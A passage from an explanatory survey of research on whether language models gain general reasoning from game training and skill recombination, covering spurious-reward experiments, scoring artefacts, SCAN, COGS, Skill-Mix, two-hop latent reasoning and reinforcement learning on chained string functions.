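If the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the forecast was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. With CRAB, self-play raised the four models' scores by 0.3 to 2.8 points over their scores after distillation. With SPIRAL's baseline, two of the models got slightly worse. CRAB's gains are small, and they appear to come from the best of several saved versions of each model, which would overstate them a little. Self-play didn't improve the models' game play much either. On variants left out of training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7%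 of its matches against a fixed opponent after distillation and 42.5% after self-play.

A larger supply of games did solve one practical problem, the growing share of draws. Two good players of tic-tac-toe always draw, and if every possible move leads to a draw, there is nothing left to learn. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25%. When they trained it on their own games with CRAB, the share fell from 7% to 5%.

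### Whether training only brings out what was already there

Game training might only make a model use abilities it already learned in pretraining. The best reason to take this possibility seriously is an experiment on mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, in some runs with rewards that didn't depend on whether its answers were right. The paper reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

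Shao and colleagues trace this to a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.05 reaches it at 0.06, but a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because probabilities stop at 1. Random rewards should push each word up about as often as down, but the limit cuts off upward pushes on rare words but not common ones, so the model's most common behaviors become more common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which apparently helped it.

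*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers*, a later review, reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also concludes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen models retrieve memorised answers.

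*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the 2025 paper argues that the limit's effect is too small to matter and that stronger models from other families can also gain from random rewards. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

A later experiment makes it unlikely that memorised test questions are the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2, an open model from outside the Qwen family, on random text with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem. The text contained no problem, and the rewards were random too. The model's accuracy on real mathematics questions still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the same random text without the instruction gave a very different result. The model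 can't have learned any mathematics from this training, so it must already have been able to do much more than its first score indicated.

SPIRAL's results partly fit the same explanation. Qwen models gained about 10 points from training on games, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2. Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematics, gained 8. The models with more mathematics in their earlier training generally gained more from the games. The comparison is imperfect, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and may have had less left to gain.

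But random rewards don't always work. When SPIRAL's model played against a random opponent, its wins had little to do with good play, and it didn't improve. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a more direct test on artificial logic problems. Reinforcement learning improved the model on other benchmarks when the rewards were correct, but not when they were unrelated to correctness. Imitating 100,000 correct proofs taught the model to solve the logic problems but didn't help on the other benchmarks. Imitation did transfer in GameSmith, perhaps because the examples included a strong model's reasoning and not just finished proofs.

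Gains from training can also look larger than they are, because base models often score badly for reasons that have little to do with ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised scores for the same models, and most of the papers had reported lower figures. Starting scores also differed across the three game studies. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% on MATH-500 in SPIRAL, 65.8% in Stratagem and 63.2% in GameSmith. SPIRAL's self-play raised the model's score by 4.8 points, less than half the 10.2-point gap between the highest and lowest of these starting scores.

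### Training on mathematics alone

If training a language model on games improves its mathematics, training it on mathematics might improve its performance in other subjects. Researchers have tested the effects of mathematics training more often because mathematical answers are easy to check.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares two ways of training a model on mathematics, reinforcement learning and imitating worked solutions. A Qwen3-14B model trained by reinforcement learning on 47,000 problems improved at mathematics, other reasoning tasks, and tasks that need little reasoning. Models trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of only a few relevant words, while imitation also changed its choice of many unrelated ones.

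*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) gives a less optimistic account, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics does less damage to other abilities than imitation does but brings limited gains outside mathematics. A 2026 study by Hu and colleagues found that the benefits stay mostly within the subjects in the training data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tries to reconcile such findings but still describes the extent of transfer as actively debated.

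Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers score answers. Lyu (2026) noticed in *Same Answer, New Box* that many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. Asked a school science question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the correct answer was B. A version trained on mathematics gave the same answer in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 such questions, the measured gain in accuracy from training was 30.6 points with this kind of program, but 9.8 points with one that also read answers in the text.

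Lyu compared models from before and after training on mathematics, in pairs. Across four pairs of this size, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics to formatting. In a pair of larger models, with 32 billion weights each, the share was about 2%, and the starting model already used the box when asked. Formatting's share of the gain can therefore be very large or almost zero, depending on the models, the prompt and the scoring program.

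Game training could benefit from the same effect, since Stratagem's prompts require boxed moves and GameSmith's examples contain them. The effect is less likely to explain the gains in mathematics, because the starting models in Lyu's tests already boxed nearly all their answers to ordinary mathematics problems and so gained almost nothing there from learning to use the box.

### Language models that learn Go

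Go would be a better test than three-card poker of whether games can teach deep planning, and at least two groups have trained language models on it. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes Mastermind-Go, which first learned to predict how a move would change the board, then learned the Go program KataGo's evaluations of positions, and then learned explanations of positions from Go books. The training was meant to improve the model's reasoning as well as its play.

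*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that LoGos is the first general language model to play Go at about the level of a professional, and that it writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it chooses a move. It also remained good at mathematics and programming, which makes it much broader than AlphaGo. This is good evidence that one set of weights can hold both kinds of skill, but it doesn't show that learning Go improved the model's mathematics. To show that, LoGos would have to do better at mathematics than a copy given the same amount of training on something else.

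### Chess lessons and schoolchildren

Education researchers have faced the same difficulty with chess, which many schools teach in the hope of improving children's mathematics. Sala and Gobet (2016) combined the results of 24 studies in a meta-analysis. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by how much individual scores vary. The value of g was 0.338 overall, 0.382 for mathematics and 0.248 for reading. A value of 0.338 means the average child who had chess lessons scored higher than about 63% of the children who hadn't.

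In a later review, Blanch (2022) calls this a rather weak effect and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.242 to 0.435. The effect was larger for longer courses, with g at 0.43 for at least 25 hours of lessons and 0.30 for fewer.

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis compared chess with ordinary school, so the chess group also had a new activity, an enthusiastic teacher and extra attention, any of which might raise scores. An active control group gets something equally new, such as lessons in another game. None of the studies combined random assignment, tests before and after, and both an active control group and one that did nothing extra. The only study with a placebo group found no difference between that group and the chess group.

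Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, ran two experiments with both active and passive control groups. In the larger one, children who had 25 hours of chess did no better at mathematics problems than children who learned checkers or had no extra lessons. Learning & the Brain's *Play More Chess, Get More Smarts?* quotes researchers who found that the benefits of other kinds of mental training were also minimal or absent when compared with an active control group.

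GameSmith's ordinary reasoning problems serve as an active control group for language models, and they reduced the apparent benefit of games in much the same way. Games may still improve other reasoning when the lessons explicitly teach general methods. Blanch cites a study in which chess improved primary school children's mathematical problem-solving only if the teacher also taught them general rules for solving chess problems. Stratagem tries something similar with a language model by grading it for abstract reasoning.

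## Tests of recombining known parts inside one network

When a language model gets better at mathematics after playing poker, it is hard to tell which skills it combined, or whether it combined any. Researchers get a clearer answer by teaching a network some parts and some of their combinations, then testing it on combinations left out of its training. People debated whether networks could pass such a test long before any were capable enough to make testing worthwhile.

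### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from a fact about speakers of English. Nobody knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. This would be a strange coincidence if people learned languages from enormous phrase books, because anyone can memorise one page of a phrase book and skip the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

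1. Thought is systematic too. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts contain the same parts, arranged differently.
3. Thoughts in a neural network have no parts. One unit stands for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", and a network can have the first without the second.
4. So the mind is not a neural network, at least at the level of description that explains thinking.

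Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to logic. A network could learn to conclude P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or to draw such conclusions only from premises with an odd number of parts. People don't have gaps like these. They accepted that someone could build a network without gaps by adding the second unit wherever there was a first. But they wanted to know what would ensure that every network had no gaps, and the only mechanism they saw was the one in ordinary computers, which follow rules that apply to any symbols of the right form.

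The third step is the weak one. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993) that if the argument worked, it would show that no network is systematic. That is not the conclusion Fodor and Pylyshyn intended, and it is demonstrably false, since they themselves grant that a network can run a conventional symbol-processing program. Chalmers traced the mistake to their picture of a network in which each thought has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thought is a pattern of activity across many units, and the patterns for two related thoughts can have a lot in common even though no single unit stands for John.

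That reply establishes that a network can be systematic, but not that training will make it so. Anyone hoping to get general ability from recombined skills needs ordinary training to produce systematic networks often enough, though not necessarily every time.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the question into an experiment. Their test, SCAN, is a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual choice for machine translation. They tried 180 versions and held back different commands for each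 test:

| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left", which the network saw only on its own | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump", which the network saw only on its own | 1.2% |

The first result was very good, and one network still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. But the new commands were mostly pairs of familiar halves joined by "and" or "after". The long commands also used only familiar words, yet the networks usually got them wrong, partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce an answer of the right length, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, which is still poor for a task that a few simple rules can solve.

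The results for "turn left" and "jump" differed so much because of how the network had used the actions in training, rather than because of the words themselves. A network that had never seen "turn left twice" had still produced LTURN many times, since "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. It had produced JUMP only in response to the bare word "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while its representation of "jump" wasn't close to that of any other word.

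Even the successful network had odd gaps. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands with plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" on one side of the "and" or "after". Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that minds with such gaps don't occur.

One fair objection is that nothing in the training data showed the network that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. Lake and Baroni thought people would manage anyway, but they also tried training the network on a few combinations containing "jump". With 8 of them, it got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network learned to recombine the word gradually, as examples accumulated, whereas someone who has grasped the rule for "twice" needs no examples of "jump twice".

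Later work mostly confirmed this but made it harder to interpret. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which every word was familiar and only the arrangement was new, as in "jump around right". Recurrent networks still didn't learn to compose. Convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors at every position, did better, but their errors followed no rule, so they hadn't fully learned the language either. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN doesn't always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to recover a command from the actions, networks that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other.

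Two tests from 2020 used more realistic language. In COGS, by Kim and Linzen, networks translate English sentences into their logical structure. A word such as "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in testing. Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but 16% to 35% on the new combinations. In CFQ, by Keysers and colleagues, networks turn questions about films into database queries. Keysers and colleagues also introduced a way to measure how new the combinations are. They used it to split the data so that the parts appear about equally often in training and testing, while the ways of combining them differ as much as possible. Networks that scored over 95% on a random split averaged below 20% on these splits.

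Language models do much better on the two later tests. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which scored 81% to 82% on COGS and 79% to 81% on CFQ. But the models scored only 12% and 18% on SCAN's long commands, and reinforcement learning afterwards brought these scores to between 18% and 23%. So pretraining doesn't give these models a rule for "twice" that they apply at any length.

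### Practising recombination itself

Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that makes networks systematic. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, proposed that training could be the mechanism, provided the network practises recombination itself. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, and it works like this:

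1. A program invents a tiny language, giving random meanings to made-up words. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "fep" might mean "do the previous thing three times".
2. The network receives a few worked examples in this language, together with a new instruction that combines the words differently.
3. It answers, and training adjusts the weights towards the correct answer.
4. The program discards the language and invents another, and so on for many thousands of rounds.

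The meaning of "dax" changes from one round to the next, so storing it in the weights doesn't help. The network benefits only from learning how to work out meanings from the examples and combine them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network handles an unfamiliar language using only the examples in its input.

People who tried the same kind of puzzle gave the rule-following answer about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well. It also made some of the same mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included typical human errors in its training. On the "jump" test in SCAN, where the older networks had failed almost completely, its error rate was below 1%.

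But the network got all of SCAN's long commands wrong, and every COGS sentence that had a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than any it had seen in training. The practice rounds had put new words into familiar kinds of structure, and the network learned to do that. That skill answers the "John loves the girl" argument, which concerns swapping words within one structure, but it gives less support to the hope that a network trained to recombine will then recombine in general. People also designed the generator of languages, and so decided what kinds of combination the network would practise.

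The approach also works beyond made-up commands. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that was trained on many tasks in a similar way and then handled combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped than when they were mixed up.

### What SCAN can't show about today's models

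Large language models can solve SCAN. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues showed an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter commands and translate those in order. The model then translated at least 99% of the commands correctly, including the long ones. They named this technique least-to-most prompting. It depends on people demonstrating how to divide the problem, but the model did the translating.

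Still, language models' success on SCAN is weak evidence of recombination. Unlike the 2017 networks, these models had already trained on ordinary English, where "twice", "left" and "and" mean much what they mean in SCAN. Sathi and Tiwari (2026), in *ORDER*, attribute the models' success to the presence of SCAN's rules in that text. The SCAN data has also been on the internet for years. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue more generally that holding back a combination is a valid test for a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained model may already have trained on text containing that combination, and nobody can fully search that text.

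Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by showing a model all 16 examples of a simple code, in which four letters, each with two possible values, determine a 4×4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four squares. The model then has to write a program that reproduces the examples. If it has identified that the letters act independently, it can write a short program. Otherwise, it has to list the cases. Scores range from 0, when the program uses none of this structure, to 100, when it uses the structure fully.

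OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, averaged 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when each controlled a column, and under 1 when each controlled four squares chosen at random. Even with random squares, its programs were almost always correct, but they just listed examples. A test that checked only the answers would have given o3-mini nearly full marks even though it hadn't found the structure. The row and column versions have the same underlying logic, but rows are easier to see in text. Newer models may well do better.

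Sathi and Tiwari, by contrast, invented facts that no model could have seen before. Their benchmark, ORDER, describes a fictional physics in about 342,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Red objects, for instance, obey the "Rubescent Decay Field". A model reads a description of a scene with two to five objects that differ in colour, shape, size and texture, and must list them in an order in which a robot could safely handle them. The score is the share of pairs in the correct order, so guessing gives 0.5.

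GPT-4.1, which hadn't trained on the rules, scored below that, apparently because ordinary expectations about objects were misleading here. It had helped write the fictional world when given the rules, so the difficulty was not in understanding them. Three small models then had further pretraining on the text, which included 70 of the scenes. The other 183 scenes combined the same properties in new ways.

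| Model | 70 scenes from the training text | 183 new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without the rules | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B, before and after training | 0.53 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training | 0.51 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B, before and after training | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.74 |

Both columns improved by similar amounts, whereas memorising the scenes would have improved only the first. This is decent evidence that the models learned rules they could apply to new combinations. However, SCAN's random split produced a similar result, and there are two further reasons for caution. First, the table shows the best of seven training recipes for each model, and simple further training on the text left Mistral and Llama scoring close to chance. Second, the correct order depends partly on each object's own properties and partly on how the objects affect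 one another, so a model that had learned only that some objects are more dangerous than others could beat 0.5 on new scenes without combining any rules about pairs.

Looking up the rules doesn't remove the difficulty either. When given relevant passages by a search program, GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least 98% of the multiple-choice questions in every category except the ordering of objects, where it scored 86%. Those questions require several rules at once. The small models scored 51% to 72% with the same kind of help.

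### When an unseen combination does nothing new

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on chains of functions, so they controlled every training example. Each input named the functions in the chain and supplied the letters to apply them to. Some networks, called direct, learned to give only the final output, while others learned to write out the result of every function along the way.

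The tests used two sets of functions. The first was the six string functions, such as sort, shift and filter. The second was six lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter with another according to a fixed random list. The lookup tables are useful because two different chains of them almost never do the same thing, and a check on 1,000 strings found no duplicates.

The first experiments used chains of two to six functions. For each length, the researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the chains and tested them on the rest. Direct networks did quite well on the longer chains of string functions. On the lookup tables they scored exactly 0% at every length, even though they had learned the training chains and could apply them to new strings. When the researchers added a seventh function that does nothing, the score on the lookup tables rose to nearly 100%.

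That would make sense if the networks were recognising chains they had already learned in another form, but not if they were combining functions. "Table 1, nothing, table 2" and "table 1, table 2, nothing" are different sequences that produce the same output, so a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Pruthi and colleagues call two chains composition-equivalent on a set of strings if they give the same output for every string in the set. For example, sort-then-shift and shift-then-sort are equivalent on strings without a z, because shifting changes the alphabetical order of letters only when it turns z into a. The experiment used strings of six different letters, and 6 in 26 of those contain a z, so the two chains agree about 77% of the time. A network that had learned one chain could therefore get 77% on the other without learning sorting as a separate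 step.

Since equivalence is often partial, the researchers had to decide how much agreement counts. They ran every pair of chains on 1,000 strings, linked any two that agreed on at least 1% of them, and treated each connected group as one class. Then they varied how many of the test chains had a classmate in the training set. These are the direct networks' scores on chains of six string functions:

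| Test chains with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

In another set of runs the lowest figure was 4%, still close to zero. The results depend heavily on the threshold for counting two chains as equivalent. When the researchers required agreement on 95% of strings, direct networks scored 84% on the supposedly new chains. That standard treats sort-then-shift and shift-then-sort as unrelated, so one can be in the training data and the other in the test data, and the network gets credit for recombining when it has already seen a near-copy. A network with 12 layers instead of 3 showed the same general pattern, and so did Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained model from Google, after fine-tuning.

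The second thing that mattered is what they call module coverage: how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. If sort always comes early in the training chains and late in the test chains, coverage is poor, even though the network has seen sort thousands of times. They measure the mismatch in positions as

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{f} P_{\text{test}}(f,j)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(f,j)}{P_{\text{train}}(f,j)}$$

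where $k$ is the length of the chain and $P(f,j)$ is how often function $f$ appears in position $j$. The value is 0 if training and test match. Suppose there are only two functions, and sort opens half the test chains but a tenth of the training chains. The first position then contributes $0.5\ln 5 + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)$, or about 0.51. They use a similar measure for which functions stand next to each other. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew, for both kinds of network.

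The two factors are hard to separate with the string functions because chains in the same class often end with the same functions. Keeping a class out of training therefore also changes which functions come last in the training chains. The lookup-table result is easier to interpret because a random split keeps the positions balanced, and the direct networks still scored zero.

Networks that wrote out their intermediate results did far better. They were nearly perfect, including on the lookup tables, when test chains were as long as the training chains. They had trouble when the length changed, because that also changes which functions appear in which positions. On the string functions, they sometimes wrote down wrong intermediate results followed by the right final answer, so they too had learned shortcuts where equivalent chains made them possible.

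A network trained only on chains of functions, and only to give the final result, may fail because it never learned the individual functions, rather than because it can't combine them without writing out the steps. Its training examples never show what any one function does by itself, which is information that intermediate results supply. Its failure therefore differs from the failure on "jump", where the network knew the word but couldn't use it in a phrase.

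*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case. Networks trained on single operations had to work out from examples which two operations to apply in a row. Networks that got perfect scores on single operations solved 13% of the combined tasks, or 14% if they trained briefly on each task's examples first. So seeing only the parts or only the wholes isn't enough. Macfarlane and colleagues' own design learns a small vocabulary of operations, applies them one at a time, and searches for the sequence that best fits the examples. They report that it beats the alternatives on tasks like these. The design is much closer to an ordinary computer program, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

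Equivalence also affects tests of larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several different programs for the same job. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning set included other programs for the same jobs, but barely rose otherwise. Replacing the programs' names with random strings didn't change this pattern. Researchers can't control the composition of real programs as tightly as that of lookup tables, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence fully explains the result.

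### Two facts that were never side by side

The same contrast between silent and written composition appears when the parts are ordinary facts. Someone who knows who wrote *Frankenstein* and where Mary Shelley was born can say where the author of *Frankenstein* was born. This is g(f(x)), where f(x) is the author. The second step is easy for a language model that writes "Mary Shelley" first. Researchers are more interested in whether it can answer without writing the name.

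Real facts make poor tests of whether a model can combine two facts, because the training text may state the combined answer directly. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), therefore fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them if they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They could combine the facts without written reasoning if both had appeared in the same document or in the prompt, or in some cases if one fact was invented and the other was real.

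One likely reason is that a transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so it has to look up the first fact early enough for later layers to look up the second. If the second fact is stored only in the early layers, the name needed to look it up arrives too late. Writing the name down solves this by sending it back to the first layer. In a 2024 experiment that fits this account, Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial facts for far longer than it took to memorise them. The networks eventually learned to combine facts without writing down the intermediate step, but only facts they had already seen in other combinations.

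Results with real facts have improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked models questions unlikely to have been written down before, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 got about 10% of two-step questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

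These findings are compatible if well-known facts are easier to use than recently learned ones. Tesla's age and radon's atomic number appear in many contexts during pretraining, and a model may store them in several places. An invented fact from fine-tuning has not appeared in such a range of contexts. This explanation is a guess, but it resembles what happened with "jump", which the network could use in new phrases after training on enough others that contained it. It also suggests that silent composition is a matter of degree, and that the early failures were wrongly treated as a fixed limit of the design.

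### Skill-Mix and the counting argument

When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to be sure that any particular combination is new. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) therefore relies on the large number of possible combinations. The model being tested is given k skills picked at random from a list of 101, along with one of 100 topics, and must write a short text on that topic using all the skills. For example, it might have to write a couple of sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, an example of self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group to one member). Another model grades the result.

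With k = 5 there are about 79 million sets of skills, and nearly 8 billion requests once topics are included. That isn't enough by itself, because the training text of a large model contains far more than 8 billion short passages. The argument also needs the skills to be rare. Suppose that each skill appears in one passage in 100 and the topic in one in 1,000, and that they occur independently. The chance that a given passage contains all six is then

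$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^5 \times \frac{1}{1000} = 10^{-13}$$

A training set of 15 trillion words contains about 300 billion passages of 50 words, so the expected number of passages matching a given request is 0.03. At least 97% of requests would therefore have no match, and a model that usually succeeds must be producing combinations it has never read. Yu and colleagues made a similar estimate and concluded that GPT-4, which did reasonably well with five skills, was doing more than repeating its training text.

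The calculation assumes that the skills occur independently, which is doubtful. Writers who use metaphor probably use irony more than most people do, and if such habits made the combinations 100 times more common, the expected number of matches would be 3 instead of 0.03. The argument still works for largely unrelated skills, and each added skill strengthens it by dividing the expected number by roughly 100.

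A more serious limitation of Skill-Mix is that skills can count as combined without depending on each other. For example, a text can contain a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next. Fitting both into a very short text is harder than it sounds, but it isn't g(f(x)), where the second step needs the result of the first. GPT-4 could therefore combine five skills in one text and still fail to say where a book's author was born without first writing out the author's name. Skill-Mix is good evidence for a looser kind of recombination, which is useful in writing and perhaps less so in mathematics.

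Smaller models can learn this looser kind of recombination from examples. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion weights on texts by GPT-4 that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four and five skills, although they had seen no combinations of that size in fine-tuning. They also got better at combining skills that were absent from the fine-tuning texts, so they seem to have learned something about combining that didn't depend on the particular skills.

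## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to combine skills by imitating texts in which GPT-4 had already combined them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

A model can score higher after reinforcement learning for two reasons. It may already have been able to combine the skills but rarely did so, and training made it do so more often. Or it may now solve problems that it practically never solved before. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities show up more often, pretraining limits what a model can combine, however long the reinforcement learning continues.

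### What many attempts can reveal

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, before and after training. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 1% to 50%. Pass@1 rises by 49 points, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. So if the gap between the base model and the trained model shrinks as $k$ grows, training has probably made existing answers more frequent. If the gap widens, the base model hardly ever found the answers that the trained model finds.

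*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute that this test started. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when $k$ was small, but that the base models caught up with or overtook them when $k$ was large. Yue's group concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. (A base model can come out ahead if training narrows the methods the model tries, so that it stops using an unusual one that occasionally worked.) Another group gave a theoretical argument for the same limit. But the developers of ProRL, a longer training procedure, reported progress on puzzles that their base model did badly at.

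The test can understate or overstate what a model has learned. It can understate gains because most benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. If the base model can solve most of them within 256 attempts, the score at large $k$ has little room to improve, and a real gain on a few hard problems barely changes the average. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, call this the "reranking illusion". They add that training on problems a model can already solve gives it little incentive to learn anything new.

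A score of zero can also mislead, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 128 attempts in about 28% of cases. With unlimited attempts, any model that sometimes guesses right would reach 100%, so the choice of $k$ is partly a matter of convention.

### Training on pairs of string functions

Yuan and colleagues avoided mixed benchmarks by inventing a task whose parts they controlled. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_15 wraps each character in angle marks, and func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». The opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the angle marks separate the two a's before func_16 can delete one.

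The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned the functions one at a time. It wrote out its reasoning with each function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result. After that, prompts identified the functions only by name. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model further on one group, and tested it on chains of functions from the other. This split largely rules out the equivalent chains that raised scores in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments.

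| Further training | Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy on chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had never trained on chains that long. The trained model's advantage on single functions and pairs shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But its advantage on chains of five grew, from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

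The model's mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the model's answers to chains of three functions. Before training on pairs, the model ignored the chain in more than half of its wrong answers, for example by working out only one function, and in most of the others it misread how the functions were nested. After training, it never ignored the chain, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

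This is good evidence that the model learned to chain functions, but it didn't learn a rule that works equally well at any length. If the model got each function right 80% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get 64% of pairs right, which matches its actual score. It would also get about 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four, but its actual scores on these were much lower. Longer strings may explain some of the shortfall, since func_15 alone triples the length of its input.

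It is also unclear how new the ability was. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested functions. Fine-tuning on single functions may have trained the model to treat every question as if it involved only one function, and training on pairs may have reversed that.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability helped with a different task, Countdown, in which the model has to combine given whole numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A model trained only on strings failed completely. A model that had also learned Countdown's basic skills through fine-tuning solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. None of the models had any reinforcement learning on Countdown.

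Practice with strings improved the model's performance on arithmetic puzzles, which counts as skill transfer. But the model needed to already know the parts of the second task. The gain also shrank quickly as the puzzles got harder, and the best model solved only about 6% of those with four numbers.

### Why simulation code gave better results than mathematics

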